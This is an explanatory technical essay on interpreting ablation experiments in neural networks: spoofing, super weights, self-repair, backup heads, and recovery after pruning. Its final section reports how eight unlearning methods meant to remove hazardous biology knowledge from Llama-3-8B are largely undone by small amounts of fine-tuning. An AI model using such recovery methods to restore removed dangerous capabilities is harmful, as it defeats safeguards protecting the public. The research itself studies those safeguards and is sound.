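Even when an ablation removes almost no information, the replacement value can mislead later layers. This effect, called spoofing, can damage the model generally or cut off its access to a single skill.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found an extreme example. In LLaMA2-7B, up to four of the roughly 40,000 activations they examined at one layer are enormous. The largest averages about 2,557, while the median is 0.2. Sun and colleagues set these few activations to zero only in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. The model's mean accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, slightly below the roughly 40% expected from guessing, and its perplexity became infinite. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

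When Sun and colleagues replaced these activations with their average values over 100 other texts, instead of with zeros, accuracy stayed at 68.94%. Those averages carry no information about the current question, so the part of these activations that varies from text to text held none of the knowledge needed for the five tests. Setting the activations to zero lowered accuracy because it removed a constant that later layers rely on. The drop therefore doesn't show that these activations held a large part of what the model knew.

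Sun and colleagues' measurements of attention suggest why the constant matters so much. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the preceding tokens. From the layer after the massive activations appear, most of that attention goes to the one or two tokens that carry them. If those activations vanish, the attention has to go to other tokens, and the heads presumably mix in material they would otherwise have ignored.

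Replacing a component's output with its average isn't always harmless. Li and Janson found that, for the median component in GPT-2 Small, replacing the output with the best constant caused only 33.0% of the loss that replacing it with the average did. An experimenter who uses averages instead of zeros can therefore still be measuring mostly spoofing.

Image-recognition networks provide a more dramatic example of recovery. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, studied networks that rescale their activations after each layer using a stored mean μ and a stored standard deviation σ:

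$$z = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here γ and β are trained weights. When an experimenter sets most of a layer's other weights to zero, its activations x vary less from image to image. The network still divides by the old σ, so z varies less too, and so does the next layer's input. If each layer keeps 90% of the variance it should have, only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, remains after 25 layers. The last layers then give nearly the same output for every image. One small network with 90% of its weights removed put more than 99.4% of its test images into a single category.

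Saikumar and Varghese repaired such networks by running a few thousand images through them and recomputing μ and σ. They used no gradients and changed no trained weights. ResNeXt-101, a large network with 80% of its weights removed, went from under 4.1% accuracy to 78.9%. MobileNet, a much smaller network, went from 0.11%, which is about chance for 1,000 categories, to 43.4%. It had scored 72.0% before pruning, so rescaling couldn't restore all of its lost accuracy.

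Most language models compute their scaling afresh for every token and store no such statistics, so this exact repair can't be used on them. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried a related one in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*. They cut 7 of the 32 layers from LLaMA-3-8B, and it kept an average of 60.0% of its original scores on nine question-answering tests. The activations reaching the layers after the cut were the wrong size, so Chen and colleagues inserted a matrix to rescale them. They calculated the matrix from 128 samples of text, without training anything, and this raised the average to 73.6%. With a better choice of layers to cut, the patch raised it from 83.8% to 87.8%.

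A third or less of the loss in these language models came from a mismatch in size that a simple correction can remove. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest came from lost content or could be recovered with a more complicated repair.

### Super weights

Ablating a single weight can have the same effect as zeroing the massive activations. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing one particular weight, out of billions, makes Llama-7B write gibberish. Most of the models examined have between one and three of these *super weights*, and the most found in any model was six.

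The super weight is in an early MLP block, in the matrix that turns the neurons' outputs into the block's contribution to the residual stream. It multiplies the output of one neuron and adds the result to one channel. When both the neuron's output and the weight are unusually large, their product dominates the channel and produces the massive activation. Zeroing the super weight shrinks that activation by 75%. Yu and colleagues compared this with zeroing 7,000 of the other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

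| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Predicting the last word of a passage | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

After the ablation, the model puts much more probability on words and punctuation that could appear almost anywhere. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. On average over 500 passages, the probability of a comma rises about tenfold.

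In the last row of the table, Yu and colleagues zero the super weight but restore the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. This recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, and they conclude that the activation explains only part of what the super weight does. The 42% may be too high, because two of the seven scores match the intact model's to the last digit. That match is odd for a model whose perplexity is still above 700, and it may be a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31%.

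Because only one weight was zeroed, we can be unusually sure that the model kept almost all of what it knew. A weight stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so someone who knew its position could try them all, and one would restore the original model exactly. Zeroing it therefore destroyed at most 16 bits of information, far too little to hold what the model needs for seven tests of science, common sense and reading. Almost all of the lost accuracy must come from lost access to that knowledge or from general damage.

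This argument weakens quickly as the number of deleted weights grows. Zeroing n weights can remove up to 16n bits, or about 47 megabytes for the 23.7 million weights of the code region in Llama-3.1-8B. That is enough to store a great deal of knowledge about programming. The bound doesn't show that the region stores such knowledge, but it can't rule that out as it does for a super weight.

### The 2026 replication

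In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the ablation on five models, using positions from Yu and colleagues' work. They tested each model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity, before and after | ARC-Easy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
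| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rises 3,663-fold, and its accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rises even more, about 4,400-fold to 42,024, yet the model still answers 60.5% of the science questions correctly and keeps nearly three quarters of its margin over guessing. OLMo's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 42,024 means that the model predicts ordinary text hardly better than it would by choosing tokens at random.

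These results are compatible because of how the test works. Subramanian and colleagues count an answer as chosen if it has the lowest perplexity of the options. Suppose that the ablation lowers the log-probability of every sensible token by the same amount c, because most of the probability has gone to useless ones:

$$\log p'(\text{token}) = \log p(\text{token}) - c$$

If an ablation lowers the log-probability of every token by c, perplexity rises by a factor of eᶜ, and c ≈ 8.4 would produce the rise in OLMo-7B. All the answer options lose the same amount per token, so their ranking doesn't change. OLMo-7B's accuracy did drop by 12.8 points, so the ablation must have disturbed the ranking as well, though much less than the perplexity would suggest. Anyone who judged this model by the text it writes would say that it had lost its knowledge of science, but its multiple-choice scores show that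 most of that knowledge is still there.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried to find super weights in five other models by looking for the largest weights. Zeroing the top two in each model had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B. Size alone is therefore a poor guide. They take this as a sign that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion because they didn't search these five models for activation spikes, which is how Yu and colleagues originally found super weights.

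When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the super weights, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. These results show that adjusting super weights alone is a bad way to improve a working model. They don't show whether a model can recover after losing its super weights, because all the training runs started from intact models.

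### Different measures, different verdicts

Two multiple-choice tests can also give conflicting results, as perplexity and multiple choice did for OLMo-7B. This happened in an ablation by Dewage and colleagues, who zeroed 7,013 randomly chosen singular values, about a fifth of the total, in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B. All of these were bulk values, below the threshold for spectral outliers.

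| Test | Before | After | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 66.0% | 25.4% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 82.1% | 64.9% | 25% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 81.2% | 77.9% | 50% |

Judged by its MMLU score, the model has lost everything it learned about academic subjects, but its PIQA score suggests only slight damage. Deleting 47,676 bulk values from the output matrices, nearly seven times as many as were deleted from the value matrices, lowered MMLU only to 60.6%, so MMLU performance must depend heavily on something the value matrices do.

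Dewage and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge rely on information spread widely over the singular values, including the bulk. If so, the deletion may have removed some of that knowledge. But the tests also differ in how they are graded. The standard testing software that Dewage and colleagues used normally grades MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For PIQA and HellaSwag, it compares the probabilities of the written-out answers. A model taking MMLU therefore has to know the right answer and also match it to its letter.

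The value matrices determine what attention heads carry from one place in the text to another, so an ablation there could plausibly break the step from answer to letter. Every question requires that step, so breaking it would explain why the scores for the sciences, the humanities, the social sciences and other subjects all ended up between 24.6% and 26.5%. But it wouldn't explain the loss of 17 points on HellaSwag, which involves no letters, so the ablation must have done some other harm too. Grading the same MMLU questions by their written-out answers would help show whether the model lost the knowledge or the connection to the letters, but Dewage and colleagues report no such comparison.

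A claim such as "the ablated model no longer knows science" therefore needs to include a named test and grading method. When two measures disagree, the higher score is better evidence of whether content remains. A model can fail a test for many reasons unrelated to what it knows, but if the test has no shortcuts, it can't do much better than chance without some relevant knowledge.

### What matched controls leave open

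One objection is that these examples all involve crude damage, which a careful experiment can rule out. Removing a super weight ruins nearly everything the model does. In the coding experiments, Mistral-7B lost all its points on HumanEval while its score on a test about everyday scenes barely moved, and zeroing an equal number of similar weights elsewhere did much less harm. These results make general damage a poor explanation for the lost coding score.

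This reply is right about general damage. It doesn't exclude lost access, because the broken connection may serve only one skill. The toy network needs just one more part to show this. Let C hold 1,000 facts about code and M hold 1,000 facts about math, each with its own gain:

$$y = g_C\, C x + g_M\, M x$$

Each question now selects a column in either C or M. Setting g_C to zero lowers the code score from 100% to 0% and leaves the math score at 100%. As a matched control, the experimenter zeroes a single randomly chosen weight elsewhere. That weight is almost certainly in C or M, where zeroing it can spoil at most one fact, so the code score stays at 99.9% or higher. Li and Subramani's measure of necessity is then about 1, its value for a perfect result. Erasing C would produce the same code and math scores, but setting g_C to zero leaves every fact about code in place.

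The survival of other skills shows that the harm is specific to code, and the matched control shows that it is specific to the chosen weights. Neither safeguard shows whether the network lost its knowledge of code or only its means of using that knowledge.

Such specific breaks may well occur in real models, since Fu and colleagues' edit targeting arithmetic seems to have reversed how the model used that skill rather than removing it.

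The way researchers choose weights also makes a broken connection more likely than one might expect. Recall that Kum and colleagues rank each weight by its value times its gradient. In the network with one gain, the loss depends on g and W only through their product, from which it follows that

$$g\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g} \;=\; \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

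The gain's score, before taking the absolute value, is the sum of the scores of all the weights in W. Unless the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the gain will rank far above any single weight that stores a fact. A search for the most important weights therefore tends to rank the places that all the content has to pass through above the weights that store it. Kum and colleagues' region has millions of weights and could well contain both. Their experiments don't show how much of the collapse comes from each.

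If Mistral-7B could still pick the correct program out of two without its code region, that would show that some knowledge of programming remained, but failure wouldn't show that the knowledge was gone. In the toy network, C can affect the output only through g_C, so without g_C the network can neither produce a correct answer nor recognize one, even though all 1,000 facts about code are still in C.

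## How other components take over, at once or after retraining

When an ablation disables the parts of a network that normally perform a skill, other parts may be able to do the same work. Some compensate within the same *forward pass* (one run of the network from input text to next-token probabilities), which researchers call *self-repair*. Others take over only after further training. An ablation therefore can't establish that the model lacks the capability, because the disabled weights may not be the only ones that can support it.

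### Direct and total effect

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. The model computes the logits from the residual stream, which is the sum of all the components' outputs. The logit of the correct token is therefore approximately a sum as well, with one term for each component:

$$\text{logit} \approx b + \sum_i \text{DE}_i \qquad\qquad \text{DE}_i = w \cdot C_i$$

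Here Cᵢ is the output of component i, w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct token's logit, and b is a constant. DEᵢ is component i's *direct effect*.

A component can also help indirectly, by supplying information that later components use. Its *total effect* includes both its direct and indirect effects. To measure it, the experimenter ablates the component, lets everything downstream respond, and records how much the logit changes.

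Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5. The experimenter replaces its output with its output on an unrelated text, which reduces its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing downstream responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes downstream made up for three fifths of the loss.

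Self-repair can also be negative. If the logit fell by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, meaning that later components did worse because they had lost an input they needed. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The size of the drop alone doesn't show which of these happened. A drop of 0.2 could come from ablating a minor head without a backup or a major head with a good one.

Rushing and Nanda ablated every attention head in Pythia-1B, a small open model, one at a time on a million tokens of text like its training data. Many heads showed self-repair on average, as did heads in other model families. But the repair was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

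Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Just before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream. The network then divides by a smaller number S′, which scales up everything that is left:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

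If S/S′ is 1.02 and the correct token's logit was 15, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change of scale would therefore explain nearly all the repair in the example above, although no component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. In a head they studied closely, replacing the output with zero shortened the stream on all the tokens where the head mattered most, and replacing it with the head's output on another text shortened the stream on 91% of them.

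Another part comes from *erasure neurons*, MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what an earlier component has written. When that component is ablated, they cancel less, which also raises the logit without any second copy of the lost computation.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind measured compensation for whole layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's attention output with its output on other prompts, then added up the resulting changes in the direct effect of every later layer. They repeated this for every attention layer and MLP block.

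In one example of the Hydra effect, researchers ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. However, almost all of that response came from MLP blocks that normally lower the most probable token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The response was therefore highly predictable, but this is not evidence that the model had a second store of facts. Attention layers did more of the compensating when the ablation was earlier in the network.

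The DeepMind researchers ruled out *dropout* as the cause of this redundancy because they had trained their model without it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which might be expected to produce redundancy. The researchers conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break a component, so that networks with some redundancy do better.

These results make a small drop in performance after an ablation hard to interpret. The researchers warn that removing the more important components may do the least visible harm.

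### Backups that look irrelevant

An experimenter who studies only the intact network can easily overlook a backup that does nothing until the main component fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such backups in GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, the *primary* heads, normally write the correct name. Earlier research had identified eight heads that back them up.

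In the intact model, the logit of "Mary" is on average 2.57 higher than that of "John" over such sentences. Ablating all three primary heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backups nearly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then ablated the primary heads again while holding the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps keep the answer right. Ablating the primary heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

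To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set 𝒮. They score the candidate by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S} \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here z with a subscript is the model's logits after ablating the heads in the subscript, and 𝓔 measures the size of the change, weighted toward tokens that were initially probable. A dormant backup scores high. An irrelevant head scores about zero because removing it never matters, and a head that is equally important in both conditions also scores zero.

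Gong and colleagues compare methods by how often each ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A random ranking would do so 50% of the time.

| What the score uses | Chance that a backup ranks above another head |
|---|---|
| Only the intact model (best of four methods) | 67% |
| Only the model without its primary heads (best of two methods) | 77% |
| The difference between the two conditions | 94% |
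| The same difference, after removing three other heads that do similar damage | 40% |

For the control in the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that were at a similar depth to the primary heads and whose removal did similar harm to the task and changed the overall output by a similar amount. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, so the method's result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, since holding the scale S fixed improved the ranking to 98%.

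The evidence beyond this one task is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran twelve tests, covering four kinds of attention head, of whether their score predicts how much repair a head does. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of the tests but averaged only 0.12. The method also requires a known primary set, and it can find only backups that respond without training.

### What backups mean for a located set

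A network with two parts shows how a search for important weights can miss one that is able to carry the capability by itself. Let the output be

$$y = p + v \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2} - p\right) \qquad \text{with } p = 1 \text{ and } v = 2$$

where y = 1 is the right answer. The primary weight p supplies the whole answer in the intact network, and the backup supplies nothing because ½ − p is negative.

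| Weights set to zero | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| p | 1 |
| v | 1 |
| p and v | 0 |

Ablating one weight at a time makes both p and v look irrelevant. A gradient score correctly gives p a high value, but the gradient of y with respect to v is max(0, ½ − p), which is zero while p is intact. The weight-times-gradient score of Kum and colleagues would therefore give v the lowest possible value, and a region made up of the highest-scoring weights would contain p but leave out v. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation in the intact model can reliably distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

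A located set may therefore leave out some parameters that can support the skill. Kum and colleagues' results for one pruned model also suggest this, because removing weights that no longer ranked as important for code still had a large effect.

Self-repair has limited relevance, however, to a skill that has already collapsed. If an ablated model fails every problem in HumanEval, any backup that acts immediately was too weak to prevent the failure. A partial backup could still exist. It might restore 70% of the lost logit at each token, which could be too little to write a whole working program. A backup might also depend on some of the deleted weights, so the ablation disabled it too. In either case the test score would be zero, but later training would have something to build on. These studies measured predictions of single tokens, such as a name or a fact, so whether programming has backups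 of this kind is an open question.

### Retraining after removing half the neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early direct test of recovery through training in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned small models, chiefly DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and DistilGPT2 (82 million), to find the names of people, places and organizations in news articles. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They retrained the model on the same task and tested it every two *epochs* (passes through the training data).

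The table gives their F1 scores for all kinds of names together. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of all the names in the text that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
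| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In a single run scored on place names alone, ablating DistilBERT's neurons for place names cut its F1 from 0.959 to 0.049. Within two epochs of retraining, F1 recovered to 0.941. A repeat with neurons for the names of people gave much the same result.

Lo and colleagues also looked at where the concept went. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had 22% of the neurons most sensitive to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it had 9%, and the layer two before it had the most, 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly over the layers. These shares are weaker evidence than they look, because Lo and colleagues define sensitivity by rank. Once pruning removes the top half of the ranking, other neurons have to fill the top places even if their behavior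 hasn't changed.

Individual neurons provide better evidence of a change. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to tokens such as "106", "Homer" and "39". After two epochs of retraining, it responded most to "Aires", "Lumpur" and "Hampshire". Another responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" from the start, and later also to "Maltese", "Palestinian" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons which already represent something similar are primed to take over the lost concept, but they say the relationship is loose and they can't draw a definite link.

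The experiment shows that a model's score can recover almost completely after falling to near zero. It is much less clear whether it shows the return of a specific deleted capability. Zeroing half of DistilBERT's neurons destroyed its ability to label any kind of name, so the damage was not specific to places, and Lo and colleagues report no random-removal control for this model. They do report one for DistilGPT2, where removing random neurons hurt performance far more than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking evidently failed to find the neurons that model depended on most.

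Another problem is that the models were retrained on the task's own training set, which could have taught them the skill from scratch. DistilBERT originally learned the task in only three epochs, so regaining most of it in two is little evidence that any knowledge survived. DistilGPT2 ended up well above its original score, so the retraining taught it something new.

It is also unclear which weights carried the recovered skill. Lo and colleagues set weights to zero and then retrain the model, but they do not state that they kept those weights at zero throughout. Their diagrams suggest that they did, since the pruned neurons are still marked as removed after eight epochs. But their abstract describes tracking the concept "in pruned neurons during retraining", which suggests that those neurons could change. If they could, retraining may have rebuilt some of them, and the recovery would not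 show that the surviving neurons can perform the skill on their own.

### Repair after removing whole layers

Larger models recover too, at least in experiments on compression. Engineers compress a language model by removing whole layers and then fine-tune it briefly to repair the damage, a step they call *healing*. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and tracked six capabilities separately.

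The removed layers were the ones that changed the residual stream least. Even so, two capabilities collapsed in every model: solving GSM8K math problems and *function calling*, in which the model has to write a command with the right function name and arguments for other software to run. The healing data covered all the capabilities in equal shares. The table gives scores as a percentage of the original model's score, with the healed scores averaged over three runs.

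| Model | Layers removed | Function calling: after removal → 1 million tokens → 4.48 million | Math: after removal → 1 million tokens → 4.48 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0 → 88 → 90 | 7 → 38 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0 → 54 → 62 | 0 → 21 → 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5 → 93 → 77 | 6 → 15 → 34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4 → 97 → 98 | 2 → 21 → 37 |

Training on a million tokens takes only a few hundred steps, and most of the Llama and Qwen runs fit on a laptop's graphics card. This much training restored function calling to at least 88% of its original level in three of the four models. Math recovered more slowly and never completely.

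The difference may come from how each skill failed. After two layers were removed, software could read Llama's output as a function call in only 6% of cases, and Qwen's in none. Many of these failures were therefore in the format of the call, regardless of what the models still knew about which function to call. A little training on correctly formed calls could repair that. A math problem requires a chain of correct steps, which may take longer to restore. Dhoka and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they tried the rescaling patch of Chen and colleagues, which restored part of the function-calling score without any training.

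A short retraining test can miss a capability that returns slowly, as math did. Dhoka and colleagues ran trials with at most 300,000 tokens of training and fitted a recovery curve to the results. For SmolLM2, the curve predicted that math would regain at most another 4% of its original score, however long the training lasted. With 4.48 million tokens of mixed data, the score rose from 6% to 34% of the original. They conclude that short trials "cannot tell a slow capability from a stuck one". The trials were also noisy, since each used 60 test questions per capability and ran once.

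Recovery also depends on which weights are trained. When Dhoka and colleagues trained only the last three layers of the cut Qwen model, its weakest capability ended at 6% of the original score. Training small LoRA corrections in every layer, with the same data, brought the weakest capability to 21%. LoRA did worse in *The Structural Scalpel* (2025), which cut consecutive layers from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and then fine-tuned the models on general instructions. Training the layers next to the cut gave average scores of 47.5% and 54.1% on seven tests, compared with 43.2% and 51.7% for LoRA throughout the network. Failure to recover a capability with one recipe therefore doesn't rule out recovering it with another recipe within the budget.

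A recovered score needs as much scrutiny as a lost one. After healing, Llama's score for producing structured data reached 149% of the original, because the model had learned a format in training that it handled poorly when intact. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (*Scalpel and Brush*, 2026) found a similar effect in a math model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had an AI agent edit at most 0.0084% of the model's weights so that its solutions to differential equations would match reference answers more closely. The match improved by 24% to 32% for one type of equation and roughly doubled for another, but the share of correct solutions didn't change, because the edits only altered the notation.

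Dhoka and colleagues trained on data similar to their tests. The math examples came from GSM8K's own training set, with answers written by the intact model and filtered for correctness. The results therefore combine ability that survived in the remaining layers with ability gained during healing, in unknown proportions. They also removed the layers that seemed least important, whereas an experimenter who wants to delete a skill removes the weights that seem most important for it. Recovery from that kind of deletion could be harder.

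### Retraining a model without its coding region

The most direct experiment would be to zero a region located for one capability in a large language model, then fine-tune the model and see whether the capability returns. Kum and colleagues report no such test, and few seem to have been published for regions tied to a single capability. Lo and colleagues come closest, but they used small models and removed half of all the neurons, which damaged performance on the whole task.

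Mistral-7B would be a good subject for a retraining experiment, since zeroing its coding region harms little besides programming. The experimenter would fine-tune the ablated model on a limited number of programs and rerun HumanEval at regular intervals. Giving the same training to a copy with a matched control region zeroed would show how much the training improves a model that can still program.

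The experiment would need two versions. In one, training could change every weight, including the deleted ones, as it could for anyone who downloads the model. Setting a weight to zero doesn't generally stop it from growing back. For a weight θ that multiplies an input x, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \delta\, x$$

where δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight's output. The gradient doesn't contain θ as a factor, so a zeroed weight can start to change at the first training step. In the other version, the experimenter would reset the region to zero after every step, which would test whether the other weights can learn to produce working programs without it.

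If the score returned only when the deleted weights could change, that would suggest the rest of the network can't easily replace what the region does within the training allowed. If the score also returned when the deleted weights couldn't change, the region would be necessary only while the other weights stay fixed.

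## Unlearned capabilities that return through fine-tuning or prompting

Few researchers have deleted a located skill from a large language model and then tried to retrain it, but many have tried to restore skills and knowledge that others had removed through unlearning. Unlearning and ablation are both meant to produce a model that fails on a target subject but still does well on everything else. Developers hope unlearning can make models safe to publish, so safety researchers have reason to check whether the unlearned material comes back, and with most unlearning methods it does so quickly.

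### How unlearning methods work

Most methods need two collections of text. The *forget set* covers the material to remove, and the *retain set* stands for everything the model should keep. The developer trains the model to minimize a combined loss

$$\alpha_f\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha_r\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where the two constants α set the balance between forgetting and keeping. The methods differ mainly in the forgetting term.

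The simplest choice, *gradient ascent*, uses the log-probability of the forget set as the forgetting term, so training makes those texts less likely. A log-probability can fall without limit, so training can keep lowering it until the model no longer writes coherent text.

*Representation misdirection* scrambles the activations instead. The developer picks a random direction u at the start and trains the model to minimize

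$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \sum_t \big\| h(t) - c\,u \big\|^2$$

where h(t) is the residual stream at token t in some middle layer and c is a large constant. On the retain set, the training holds h(t) near its original value. Texts about the unwanted subject then send a large meaningless vector to the later layers, and other texts don't.

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the direction in which a model's activations are shifted matters. Zephyr-7B originally answered 54.4% of a set of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity correctly. Shifting its activations in a random direction lowered this to 25.6%, about the score from guessing. A direction that represents truthfulness lowered it to 28.2%, and one that represents positive sentiment lowered it to 26.5%. The model shifted in the positive-sentiment direction also misclassified 45% of negative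 reviews as positive, up from 13%.

None of these directions is related to pathogens or hacking. The score seems to fall because the later layers receive activations far from those they normally receive, much as in the spoofing that Li and Janson found in ablation experiments. This would block access to the knowledge without erasing it.

Dang and colleagues list another family of unlearning methods, which find the parameters most responsible for the target knowledge and prune or edit only those. Ablating such parameters is therefore one way of unlearning, but the most thorough recovery experiments tested other families.

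### Recovery after eight unlearning methods

Che and colleagues applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using up to 1,600 passages of hazardous biology as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia as the retain set. They saved eight versions of the model per method and picked the best by an *unlearning score*:

$$S(M') = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{W(M) - W_{\text{guess}}}$$

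W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U is a weighted average of scores on three tests of general ability, M is the original model, and M′ is the unlearned model. An unlearned model scores 1 if its accuracy on WMDP-Bio falls to chance and U does not fall.

They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven procedures. Five changed only the input, and six altered the model itself by disturbing its activations, pruning it or fine-tuning it. Each procedure made the same change for every question, so the change couldn't supply the answer to a particular question.

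The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio as a percentage, and guessing would score 25%. The share regained is calculated from the rounded scores. MT-Bench grades long written answers out of 10, so it shows whether the model can still write.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best input-based test | Best test that alters the model | Share of the lost score regained | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
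| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | | 7.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% | 1.3 |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% | 7.1 |
| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% | 1.2 |
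| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% | 7.8 |

Changing the input raised none of the eight unlearned models above 39%, but changing the models themselves raised seven of them to between 57% and 71%. The model unlearned with Representation Rerouting had the best score on the usual measure of unlearning, 0.96 out of 1, yet it regained 91% of what it had lost.

Fine-tuning on biology papers was especially effective, even though no run used more than 16 training steps or 128 passages. Six of the eight models gained more than 25 points after a single step on 64 passages.

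This experiment does not rule out that those passages taught the models biology from scratch. There is some reason to doubt it, since none of the procedures that altered the intact model raised its score by more than a point, but that model had already learned most of what such papers could teach it. A model that never learned biology would be a better comparison, and the experiment doesn't include one.

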